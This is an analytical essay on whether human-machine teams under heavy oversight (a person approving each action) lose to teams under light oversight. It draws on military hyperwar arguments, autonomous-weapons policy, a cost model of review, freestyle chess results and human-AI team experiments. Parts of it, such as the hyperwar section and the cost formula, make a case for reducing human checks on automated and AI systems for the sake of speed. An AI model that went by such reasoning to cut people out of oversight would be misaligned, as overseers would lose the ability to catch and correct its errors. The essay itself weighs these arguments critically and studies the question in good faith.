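# Do human-machine teams with heavy oversight lose to teams with light oversight?

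## What heavy and light oversight mean, and how one could lose to the other

Human oversight of a machine means that people check what the machine does, limit it, or stand ready to stop it. Banks, power stations, hospitals and armies all run automated systems with human oversight. Ordinary offices now also have to choose how much oversight to use as AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools, become more common. Under heavy oversight, a person must examine and approve each machine action, or each important one, before it takes effect. Under light oversight, the machine acts by itself while people set its goals and limits, watch it, and rarely intervene.

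Some writers, most of them writing about war, argue that a team under heavy oversight will lose to a rival under light oversight because people are slow. Few researchers have tested this directly by keeping the people and the machine the same and changing only the amount of checking. Most experiments compare people alone, machines alone and mixed teams. These comparisons can show whether a person adds anything, but they are little help in working out how often that person should step in.

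### Approval, veto and advance limits

The main forms of oversight are approval, vetoes and advance limits, and an ordinary bank account has all three. With approval, the machine waits until a person says yes. For example, a banking app holds a transfer to a new payee until the customer confirms it. Engineers and soldiers often call this having a "human in the loop". With a veto, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. An electricity company, for instance, announces a direct debit some days ahead and takes the money unless the customer cancels. The usual name for this is "human on the loop". Advance limits are rules that people set before the machine runs and that it cannot break, such as a daily cap of £50 on a teenager's card.

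Oversight is heavy if a person has to approve the machine's actions before it takes them, and light if people can veto actions or set limits in advance but don't have to approve anything. Real arrangements mix the two. For example, a payment app that asks before paying a new payee will usually pay a familiar one without asking.

People can oversee a machine before it acts (by testing it, limiting it or approving its plan), while it is acting, or afterwards, as when a customer reads a bank statement and disputes a charge. Checking afterwards works well where someone can undo the damage, as a bank can by refunding a payment, but a missile strike can't be undone. How well a veto works depends on how long people have to use it, which is days for a direct debit and may be seconds for the crew of an air defence battery.

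Oversight also varies in how much the reviewer can check. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that in military AI, putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. The person needs time, information, enough skill to judge the case and the authority to refuse. Two organisations can both claim that a human approves every action, even if one gives the reviewer ten minutes with the raw evidence and the other gives four seconds and an approve button.

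The phrase "each action" is itself ambiguous. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Some homing missiles are semi-autonomous. The operator selects the target, and the missile then makes all its own steering corrections. This counts as heavy oversight if the "action" is the attack, but not if each steering correction is an action.

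### Where the claim comes from

The boldest version of the claim comes from John R. Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition. Their article "On Hyperwar" appeared in the US Naval Institute's magazine in 2017, and C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) brought it to a wider defence readership. They define hyperwar as conflict in which people have almost no part in the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of combat decisions.

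Husain and Allen, in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their book, give two reasons why the side with fewer human decisions should win. First, people take time to reach a decision, and after making many they tire and fall back on instinct. Second, software is easy to copy, so a force can make thousands of decisions at once and bring many sensors and weapons together at one point before the enemy can reinforce it. A smaller force that does this repeatedly could beat a larger one.

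This argument rests on human limits, no trial supports it, and one of the two men sold AI for a living. Part of their evidence on tiredness is also weak. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who ruled badly for lack of glucose. The finding comes from a study of Israeli parole hearings, and critics have since traced at least some of the effect to the order of the cases. But the point about numbers is hard to dismiss, because a staff of reviewers can't grow as easily as a set of programs.

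Chinese officers were making similar arguments in the same year. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, surveyed open Chinese-language sources and found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point past which the human mind cannot keep pace with combat. Commanders would then keep final authority, but instead of approving each decision they would hold a veto or set limits in advance.

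Kania doubted that the PLA had any consensus on the matter. She noted that its leaders like to centralise control, which could make them as reluctant to trust a machine as they are to trust a junior officer. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then ran the military's science and technology commission, expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine. Much of the excitement came from the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, on which the PLA held seminars. Go is a poor test of what happens when one side stops to check, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and they take turns. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* later found that many Chinese experts were uneasy about using AI they could not sufficiently trust.

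American officials now also argue for speed, though usually a different kind. In a Pentagon memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He was writing about how quickly the department buys, fields and updates AI. For example, he wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. An army could do all of that and still have a person approve every strike, so the memorandum only loosely supports the claim about oversight.

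The American policy on human control of weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase does not require them to approve each action, and it has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

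President Trump ordered an update to the directive in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, and a week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned a hurried rewrite could curtail human judgment. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promises faster adoption but also systems that stay "steerable, controllable". In July the update was still pending, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observed that only policy limits some weapons to semi-autonomous use, since their technology would allow more autonomy. The Senate panel's proposal calls for human supervision and a means to intervene or terminate. This is a veto, so even the lawmakers who want firmer rules are asking for lighter oversight than approval. Meanwhile the Pentagon is setting up a command for such weapons. In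 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported in December on its timetable, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

### The case for teams, and the danger of speed

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, has made the best-known case for keeping people and machines together. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), he argued that each has advantages the other lacks, and took his model from "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play on the same side. In a 2016 paper on "centaur warfighting", he called humans versus automation a "false choice". His argument favors mixed teams over machines alone but doesn't settle how often the person should intervene. In a centaur team, the machine could need the person's approval to act, or it could act unless the person vetoes it.

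In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke accept that human-machine teams will fight future wars, but they expect AI to direct groups of people in key kinds of combat, rather than people directing groups of robots. Scharre has become more worried about pace. In CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), he explains why armies are heading for a "battlefield singularity", the term Kania had found in Chinese writing. He means this as a warning, and he concedes that speed can push people out whether or not they add something.

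In "When Speed Kills" (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz accepts that speed can win and asks what happens when both sides have it. The abstract of his talk of the same title (GovAI, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*) lists arms races, instability in a crisis and escalation in war as the outcomes to examine. In remarks summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, he argued that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. Automated early warning might spot threats sooner and more reliably, but it might also raise more false alarms, with less human judgment to catch them.

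Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add that automation used well could give leaders more time in a crisis. If a machine gathers and sorts the evidence faster, people have longer to think about it.

So Horowitz and the hyperwar writers can both be right. A country that checks every action may lose to one that doesn't, but both countries may be worse off if neither checks than if both do.

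### When review pays

Whether a particular check is worth having depends on a few quantities that one can write down:

- p is the chance that the machine's action is wrong.
- c is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action.
- L is the loss from a wrong action.
- f is the chance that the reviewer blocks a right action.
- G is the gain from a right action.
- D is the cost of delay, and R is the cost of the reviewer's time.

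Without review, an action is worth (1−p)·G − p·L on average. With review, the team keeps only the right actions that the reviewer lets through and suffers only the wrong ones that the reviewer misses, so the action is worth (1−p)·(1−f)·G − p·(1−c)·L − D − R. Subtract the first expression from the second, and review pays when

p·c·L > (1−p)·f·G + D + R.

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the loss from good actions that the reviewer spoils, plus the loss from waiting and the cost of the work.

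Suppose a machine is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly blocks 4% of its good actions, each of which would have gained 10. If an error loses 100, review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3.0 per action and forfeits 0.95 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.38. Review is then worthwhile as long as the combined loss from delay and the reviewer's time is less than 2.62 per action. If an error loses only 10, review saves 0.3 and still forfeits 0.38, so it is a net loss even when the reviewer is free and instant. With no delay and no wages, review breaks even when an error loses about 12.7.

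Review can stop being worthwhile when the machine improves, even if the reviewer is as good as before. If the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and the loss from each error stays at 100, review saves 0.3 per action but forfeits 0.40. Review becomes worthwhile again if the loss from each remaining error is ten times as large.

The formula compares approval with no check at all. If the alternative is a veto that already catches 20% of the errors, only the extra 40 percentage points that approval catches count in its favor, and its saving in the first example falls from 3.0 to 2.0. The formula also treats a blocked action as worth nothing, although a skilled reviewer might replace it with something better. D is seldom a fixed number, and in a contest it includes whatever the opponent does while the reviewer is reading.

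### How a reviewer becomes a bottleneck

Delay also depends on how busy the reviewer is. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI can shorten the work before a decision to almost nothing, but a person at the "decide" step keeps the whole cycle at human speed. Queueing theory shows that delays start before the reviewer reaches full capacity.

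In the simplest queue, cases arrive at random and one reviewer takes a varying amount of time on each. The mean time from arrival to decision, in hours, is 1/(capacity − arrivals), where both are hourly rates. Suppose the reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour, or one a minute, on average. With 50 arrivals an hour, the mean time is six minutes, of which five are waiting. With 59, it is an hour. Above 60, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no stable average. At 70 arrivals an hour, about 80 cases are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift.

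We can now add this delay to the break-even rule. In the first example, review is worth 2.62 per action before delay. We ignore wages and assume that each minute of waiting lowers that value by 0.1.

| Cases arriving per hour | Mean time to a decision | Cost of delay | Net value of review per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 0.2 | +2.42 |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 0.6 | +2.02 |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 2.0 | +0.62 |
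| 58 | 30 minutes | 3.0 | −0.38 |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 6.0 | −3.38 |

An increase from 57 to 58 cases an hour turns a useful check into a harmful one. The manager of such a desk could hire a second reviewer or send only the important cases for approval. The easiest remedy is for the reviewer to spend half as long on each case. That doubles capacity to 120 an hour, and at 59 arrivals an hour the mean time drops from an hour to about one minute. The procedure looks unchanged because a person still approves every action, but c, the chance that the person notices an error, has probably fallen.

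### Automation bias and the tired watcher

Besides hurry, automation bias also lowers c. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People follow advice they could have seen was wrong, and they miss problems because the machine raised no alarm. The crews of the US Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 are a standard military example. In the extreme case, the reviewer approves everything, so c and f are both zero. The review then adds delay and wages with no benefit, and the team would lose to one with no reviewer.

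In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who run automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, she wrote that even a well-motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. The skills needed to take over also fade without practice, and people need them when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge added that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

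This gets worse as the machine improves. A reviewer who checks 50 cases an hour comes across an error about every 24 minutes if the machine's error rate is 5%. If the rate is one in a thousand, the reviewer comes across one every 20 hours of work, after roughly a thousand correct actions.

Bainbridge's argument counts against light oversight as much as heavy. A veto works only if the person who holds it notices in time that it is needed, and that person has even less to do than someone who must press a button for every case. Limits set in advance are the exception, because a £50 cap works just as well when nobody is paying attention. But whoever sets a limit has to foresee what might go wrong.

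### Three senses of losing

A team can lose by being slower, by doing worse on average, or by suffering worse disasters. Arguments about oversight often switch between these meanings. Waiting for approval almost always makes a team slower than the same machine acting alone, and the slower team loses when only the first to act gains anything, as in a race to hit a target before it moves. In other situations, a slower team can still do better. In the worked example where an error loses 100, an action is worth 4.5 on average without review and 7.12 with it, before subtracting wages and losses from delay.

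Rare disasters are harder to see. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, automation can make failures less common but far more serious. For example, a machine might gain 10 on nearly every action but lose a million once in 100,000 actions. Over the long run, the losses would cancel the gains. With the reviewer from before, whose delay and wages cost 1 per action, each action would be worth about 4.6 on average.

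If an experimenter tests both teams on 1,000 actions, there is a 99% chance that no disaster occurs. In that case, the unreviewed machine scores 10 per action against 8.6 for the team with the reviewer, and the experimenter would correctly report that light oversight won the trial. Records of real accidents are better evidence about disasters, but they seldom include a second team that did the same work under different oversight.

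## Computer-assisted chess, from 2005 to correspondence chess today

Chess comes close to supplying that second team. Every game has a clear result, the clock penalises both sides for delay, and between 2005 and 2014 organisers let people with computers play against computers playing alone. In this "freestyle" chess, players may use any program, database or human adviser. Some enter as a centaur, the kind of mixed team that Scharre took as his model, and choose each move with the programs' help. Others start an engine, a program that chooses moves by itself, and leave it to play.

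A centaur works under heavy oversight because the person chooses every move and enters it by hand. An engine alone works under light oversight. Its owner picks the hardware and loads an opening book (a stored list of good first moves), then stays out of the game. The person in a centaur also contributes ideas and often brings extra computers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of checking moves. The comparison also can't show how many moves needed a person.

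### What the person in a centaur did

Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, wanted people and machines to play as partners. According to a history by the player Ozymandias (2019), Kasparov first tried this in public in June 1998 in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov. The larger experiment was a series of eight online tournaments from 2005 to 2008, with $132,000 in prizes. Players call them the PAL/CSS tournaments, after their sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and their organiser, the German magazine *Computerschach und Spiele*.

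Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first freestyle tournament. This was a shock because their ratings were so low. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, and put some of their opponents 1,000 points higher. On the Elo scale, which measures chess players' strength, the stronger player's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is the difference in ratings and a draw counts as half a point. That share is 76% for a gap of 200 and 99.7% for a gap of 1,000. In the final, the amateurs won 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Some onlookers suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs, which he denied.

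In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) explained how they worked. For each move, they usually picked up to three candidates, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, whose tendencies they had studied.

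They also prepared openings and managed the clock. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game against Dobrov in hundreds of practice games. Each move added 15 seconds and the pair were playing from memory, so by move 16 they had gained two minutes, while Dobrov was down to about 54 of his 60 minutes. They later used this extra time to work out which plans succeeded. At move 23 nearly every engine preferred a quiet pawn move. The amateurs considered it for some time, then overrode the engines with a queen move, which they thought would drive Dobrov's queen to a worse square. They admitted that the time limit was too short for this method in very complicated positions, and one opponent almost knocked them out.

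### Kasparov's lesson about process

Four days before the amateurs won, ChessBase concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Kasparov drew a different lesson in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), in a passage quoted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). He wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. By process he meant the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions.

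One tournament is weak evidence for this. The final was three draws and a single win, and the amateurs had three computers. Their later results are a fairer measure. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, who helped run the series and also played in it, published a freestyle rating list in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). After 65 games, the amateurs' team ranked 33rd of 118 with a rating of 2616, ahead of the grandmaster Tony Kosten on 2560. The team of Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka and sometimes had a grandmaster to help him, was rated 2740. With that gap, the amateurs would be expected to score only a third of the points against Rajlich's team. So a good process could help amateurs outperform some grandmasters, but experts who also had a good process performed better than the amateurs.

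Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch later compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025), they found no correspondence between the two. This at least partly supports Kasparov, because skill at running and comparing machines seems to be separate from skill at chess.

### How engines did without a person

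Engines playing alone did better in these tournaments than the story of the amateurs suggests. The second event, in spring 2006, had 146 entrants, including nearly 100 centaurs and 24 engines that played every round without human intervention. Each side had 45 minutes plus five seconds a move. An engine entered by Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in the chess world, won the main stage with 7.5 points out of 8.

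Nickel reported in *Freestyle tournament* (2006) that four of the eight finalists were engines. That count is correct only if it includes Hydra, a special-purpose chess computer in Abu Dhabi whose team won the final. ChessBase's summary described the team as "driven by" the program, which doesn't make clear how much a person intervened. Shoresh and Loewenstein write that centaurs (human-engine teams) consistently came first in the series, but an engine playing alone may have won this tournament.

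Nickel wondered whether the short time limit had helped the engines, and the organisers lengthened it to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Dagh Nielsen, the runner-up at the fourth event in autumn 2006, estimated that engines made up 30% to 50% of the early field, as Nickel quoted in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (2006). Only two of the ten finalists were engines, and they shared third place. Nickel called the centaurs' dominance clear but lucky, since one of the engines lost its last game and would have tied for first if it had won.

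People also lost points through mouse slips, which engines don't make. In the final of the third event, the player known as Campolungo made one on move 17 that turned an equal position into a lost one. He made another three rounds later. Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, advised players to take a few seconds over each mouse move. Still, he thought that the human players' positional ideas, rather than their hardware, had decided that final.

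ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing on its own had won the main stage of the sixth event, in June 2007. It came sixth of ten in the final, where it lost in the first round in 26 moves to a team run by the English IT expert Nick Carlin. Carlin played a fairly new move that took the engine out of its opening book, but it went on playing fast. Three moves later he played a bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice further ahead than the engine was then searching. A person had prepared the trap to exploit a known weakness, and the engine's owner had left nobody at the board to notice that it needed to slow down.

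But people used the word "centaur" loosely. In the same final, Dennis Breder tied for second place after playing only two of his nine games as a centaur. In the other seven, he left the moves to an engine with a strong opening book.

From the seventh event on, the organisers banned automatic play, largely because engines kept crashing or losing their connections, so the last two tournaments provide no comparison between centaurs and engines. In the organisers' guide for 2008, published by ChessBase, Nickel wrote that person and machine together had proved "considerably stronger than pure engines". That is a fair reading of the finals, but he was promoting this kind of chess, and engines had twice won a main stage.

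### Regan's measures of move quality

A tournament result depends on pairings and luck, so the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan analyzed the moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan (2013) ran thousands of performances through Stockfish 4, an engine released years after the games. The main comparison used 850 performances from the PAL/CSS series and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He calculated how often each player chose Stockfish's top-ranked move and how much worse the player's moves were, on average, than the top-ranked one. He measured this average error both in raw terms and scaled to allow for positions where one side was already ahead.

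Freestyle players were far ahead on matching moves, with 8 of the best 10 performances, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100. On the two error measures, they had slightly fewer than half of the top places. Many of the competing performances on those measures came from matches in which engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, more time than most freestyle players got.

One possible reason for the split is that a person who compares several engines will tend to play the move the engines agree on, which another engine is likely to choose too. The error measures are more closely tied to the result of a game because they reflect how much the bad moves worsened a player's position. Regan's freestyle group also covers the whole PAL/CSS series, including entrants who let an engine play alone, which makes it harder to compare human-machine teams with engines. His study is decent evidence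 that freestyle players were at least as good as engines from 2005 to 2008, but weak evidence that human involvement improved their play.

### The Freestyle Battle 2014

By 2013 some players thought that people no longer added anything to a computer's play in games of 90 minutes a side, though they still did with a day per move. The economist Tyler Cowen reported this view from a forum debate in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*. He expected people's contribution to fall to zero, or below zero once their mistakes were counted.

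In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky (2014) describes using a 2008 version of Rybka in a match against Stockfish 5, an engine rated about 240 points higher. He lost the first two games. At that gap, Rybka alone would be expected to score 20%, so two losses can't show that he added nothing. His notes on his mistakes are more useful, because they show how a human can make the team worse. In the first game he "blindly followed" Rybka's top choice into a lost pawn, and later rejected a good suggestion because he had lost faith in Rybka. In the second he overrode Rybka correctly on move 16 and held the position for 40 more moves. Then, exhausted, he quickly played a move that Rybka had briefly rated best, and it lost the game.

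The closest thing to a direct test was the Freestyle Battle 2014, in which 30 invited players met each other once, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, players could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play. Sixteen always played as centaurs, two always let an engine play, and the rest switched. Nickel (2014) gave the results in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* after 18 of the 29 rounds, when centaurs had played engines 96 times. The draws and percentages for each color below follow from his figures.

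| Centaurs against engines | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Centaur with Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |
| All games | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 55.7% |

The centaurs took 53.5 of the 96 points, or 55.7%, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. With wins counted as 1, draws as 0.5 and losses as 0, the 96 results have a standard deviation of 0.305. Dividing that by the square root of 96 gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. The centaurs scored 5.7 percentage points above even, or 1.84 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed to reject luck as the explanation at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 Elo points behind to 84 ahead.

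The centaurs also had White, the side that moves first, in 12 more games than the engines. If we give the two colors equal weight, the centaurs' score drops to 54.4%, a lead of about 31 Elo points, or only 1.5 standard errors. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White. Nickel inferred that their advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one.

Hardware complicates the result further. Two participants in Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores, while most players used ordinary PCs with four or six. Cryptic and the centaurs each won four of their 30 games against each other and drew the other 22. The centaurs scored 58.3% against all other engines. A faster computer may have helped about as much as a person did, but nobody assigned people or hardware at random, so we can't tell from these games.

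Nickel listed the drawbacks of having a person involved as well as the benefits. Centaurs needed more time to operate their programs, and they made slips and misread the analysis. An engine playing from its opening book lost no time, so it gained up to 15 seconds on every move. An engine could also use all of its opponent's thinking time to work out replies, and nobody interrupted its search. Several helpers could share the analysis, but coordinating them took time too.

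He also described a game in which the centaur Erdogan Günes, playing Black, missed a win because he trusted his engines too much. They rated the winning check as a draw, so he chose an equal endgame. In later tests on an ordinary four-core computer, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the win, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show any sign of it. This is automation bias, but an engine alone might well have missed the win too.

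Anson Williams and a team of helpers won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points out of 29, a point ahead of the field (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Sponsored freestyle chess then faded. In 2019, Ozymandias could name only one later sponsored tournament of note, a $20,000 event in 2017.

### A centaur made of two programs

David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein of the Hebrew University built a version of the centaur that they could test over thousands of games. They replaced the person with Maia, a program that learned from human games to play like a strong club player. Its partner was Leela, a program that learned only by playing against itself. Each program proposed the move it rated best in the current position, without looking ahead.

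At every turn, both programs proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played it. If they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of the two. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, starting from 500 opening positions with each color once. Only the manager changed from one test to the next, so the experiment isolates the choice of when to trust which partner. These are the scores for two partners of nearly equal strength, where 1 would mean winning every game:

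| Who chose the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Expert manager, looking one step ahead | 0.4775 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which rated both proposals and chose the higher-rated one. Letting it search more deeply helped little. At its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself, but as a manager it never scored above 0.501. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that this is because it rated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would have to. For example, it might choose an attack that wins only if ten exact moves follow.

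To build the trained manager, the researchers took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played the game out after each proposed move, and recorded which one led to the better result. They then trained a network to predict which partner to trust from the position alone. It never saw the proposed moves, and nobody taught it the rules. It still beat the expert, and its gain over Maia alone works out to about 100 Elo points. It had learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a manager needs some knowledge of the game, but not more than its partners have.

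The oracle is only a benchmark, because it had a copy of the opponent, which no real player would have. It used the copy to play out both proposals and see which turned out better. Its score of 0.799 means that the two partners together proposed enough good moves to win most of their points, provided someone could tell which moves those were.

The researchers then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions, strengthening the opponent to match. Both the expert and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone at the first step, but neither did at the next two. The oracle still made large gains by using Maia sparingly. A weak partner could therefore still help a much stronger one, but only in a few important positions that the expert and the trained manager couldn't pick out.

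This is the most useful result in the chess literature on how often to intervene. With a much stronger machine, the best policy would be to override it rarely and at the right moments, and frequent intervention by someone who can't recognise those moments gains nothing. A rule for identifying them would also be hard to write. The researchers tried a simple weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and legal moves, but it ended up choosing the same partner every time.

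No people took part, though. Maia picks the same move as a human player a little over half the time, and a real centaur can do more than choose between two proposals. The trained manager had also learned to handle only one pair of programs against one opponent.

### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

Correspondence chess players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Delay has almost no downside. If a person can still improve on an engine when given plenty of time, the improvement should appear in correspondence games.

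For a while, correspondence players could still win by finding ideas that engines missed. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022, described two of his older wins in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one, he found a new 21st move leading to an endgame that the engines of the time could not calculate far enough ahead to evaluate. In the other, from 2017, he played an idea that both people and engines had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece.

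Edwards thinks engines built on neural networks have since closed most of these gaps. In the world final, he tried to force one of Sergey Osipov's pawns forward with slow manoeuvres. After 37 moves, it was still two squares short of where Edwards wanted it. The next step would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules of chess. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

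He won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error in entering a move, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Leaving that player's games aside, the other 120 in the final produced one ordinary win, by Osipov against Thomas Schwetlick. Edwards wrote in 2023 that strong events were regularly ending without a single win. By contrast, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, before engines mattered, with 12 more wins than losses.

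The draws don't prove that people now add nothing to an engine. Every finalist could use the same kinds of engines, and the final included no engines playing alone for comparison. If each person had added the same amount, the games would still have been level.

Chess itself also seems to leave little room for a difference to show in the results. Most experts believe that a game without mistakes is a draw, and once both sides play well enough to hold that draw, playing better does not improve the result. With one decisive game in 120, even a player who had won every decisive game would have scored only 50.4%, a lead of about 3 Elo points, however much better the player's moves were.

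The final does show that the person's work had come to achieve little for the time it took. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and failed. He expects doctors, lawyers and accountants to follow correspondence players within a decade, but chess is a poor guide to other professions because few of them have a natural limit on how good a result can be.

The Top Chess Engine Championship, in which engines play each other, avoids endless draws by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions. Correspondence organisers could get the lost information back by having centaurs play unassisted engines from such positions, giving each side the better position once.

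## Experiments in which people review AI decisions

Researchers have also tested human-machine teams outside chess, on tasks such as reading X-rays and spotting fake reviews. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

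In more than 95% of the mixed teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these teams worked under heavy oversight. When the AI worked alone, it had no oversight, so the experiments don't test teams in which a person intervenes only occasionally.

To combine scores as different as accuracy and error, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The mixed teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, the average mixed team scored at about the 41st percentile of the better one's scores. The teams did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64.

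The better of the two is a strict benchmark, and it isn't quite the right one for a question about oversight. A manager who removes the reviewer is left with the AI, even on a task where people are better. Compared with the AI alone, the mixed teams were 0.30 ahead, although the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the lead could be luck. That average combines two opposite results:

| Who did better alone | Number of results | Mixed team against AI alone | Mixed team against the better of the two |
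|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Person | 121 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
| All | 370 | +0.30 | −0.23 |

Giving a person the final word made the results worse when the AI was better than the person, and much better when the person was better than the AI. Much of the 2.20 gain over the AI alone arose because a person who is better than the AI can ignore it. The 0.46 gain over the person alone is more impressive because it means those teams did better than either the person or the AI working alone.

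The type of task mattered too. Mixed teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27 when people had to choose between options or give a number, but were ahead by 0.19 when they had to create something open-ended, such as a piece of text. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, and the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or rejecting a machine's action is a choice between options, so the 0.27 shortfall is the relevant figure here.

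Most of these experiments had no opponent and little time pressure, and they reported average scores. Some tested people on as few as 15 images, far too few to include a rare disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues say that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very damaging errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

### Fake reviews and birds

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the split especially clearly. Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong recruited people from the same pool and gave them several tasks, all with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In some conditions, people also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on the type of case they were judging.

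| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

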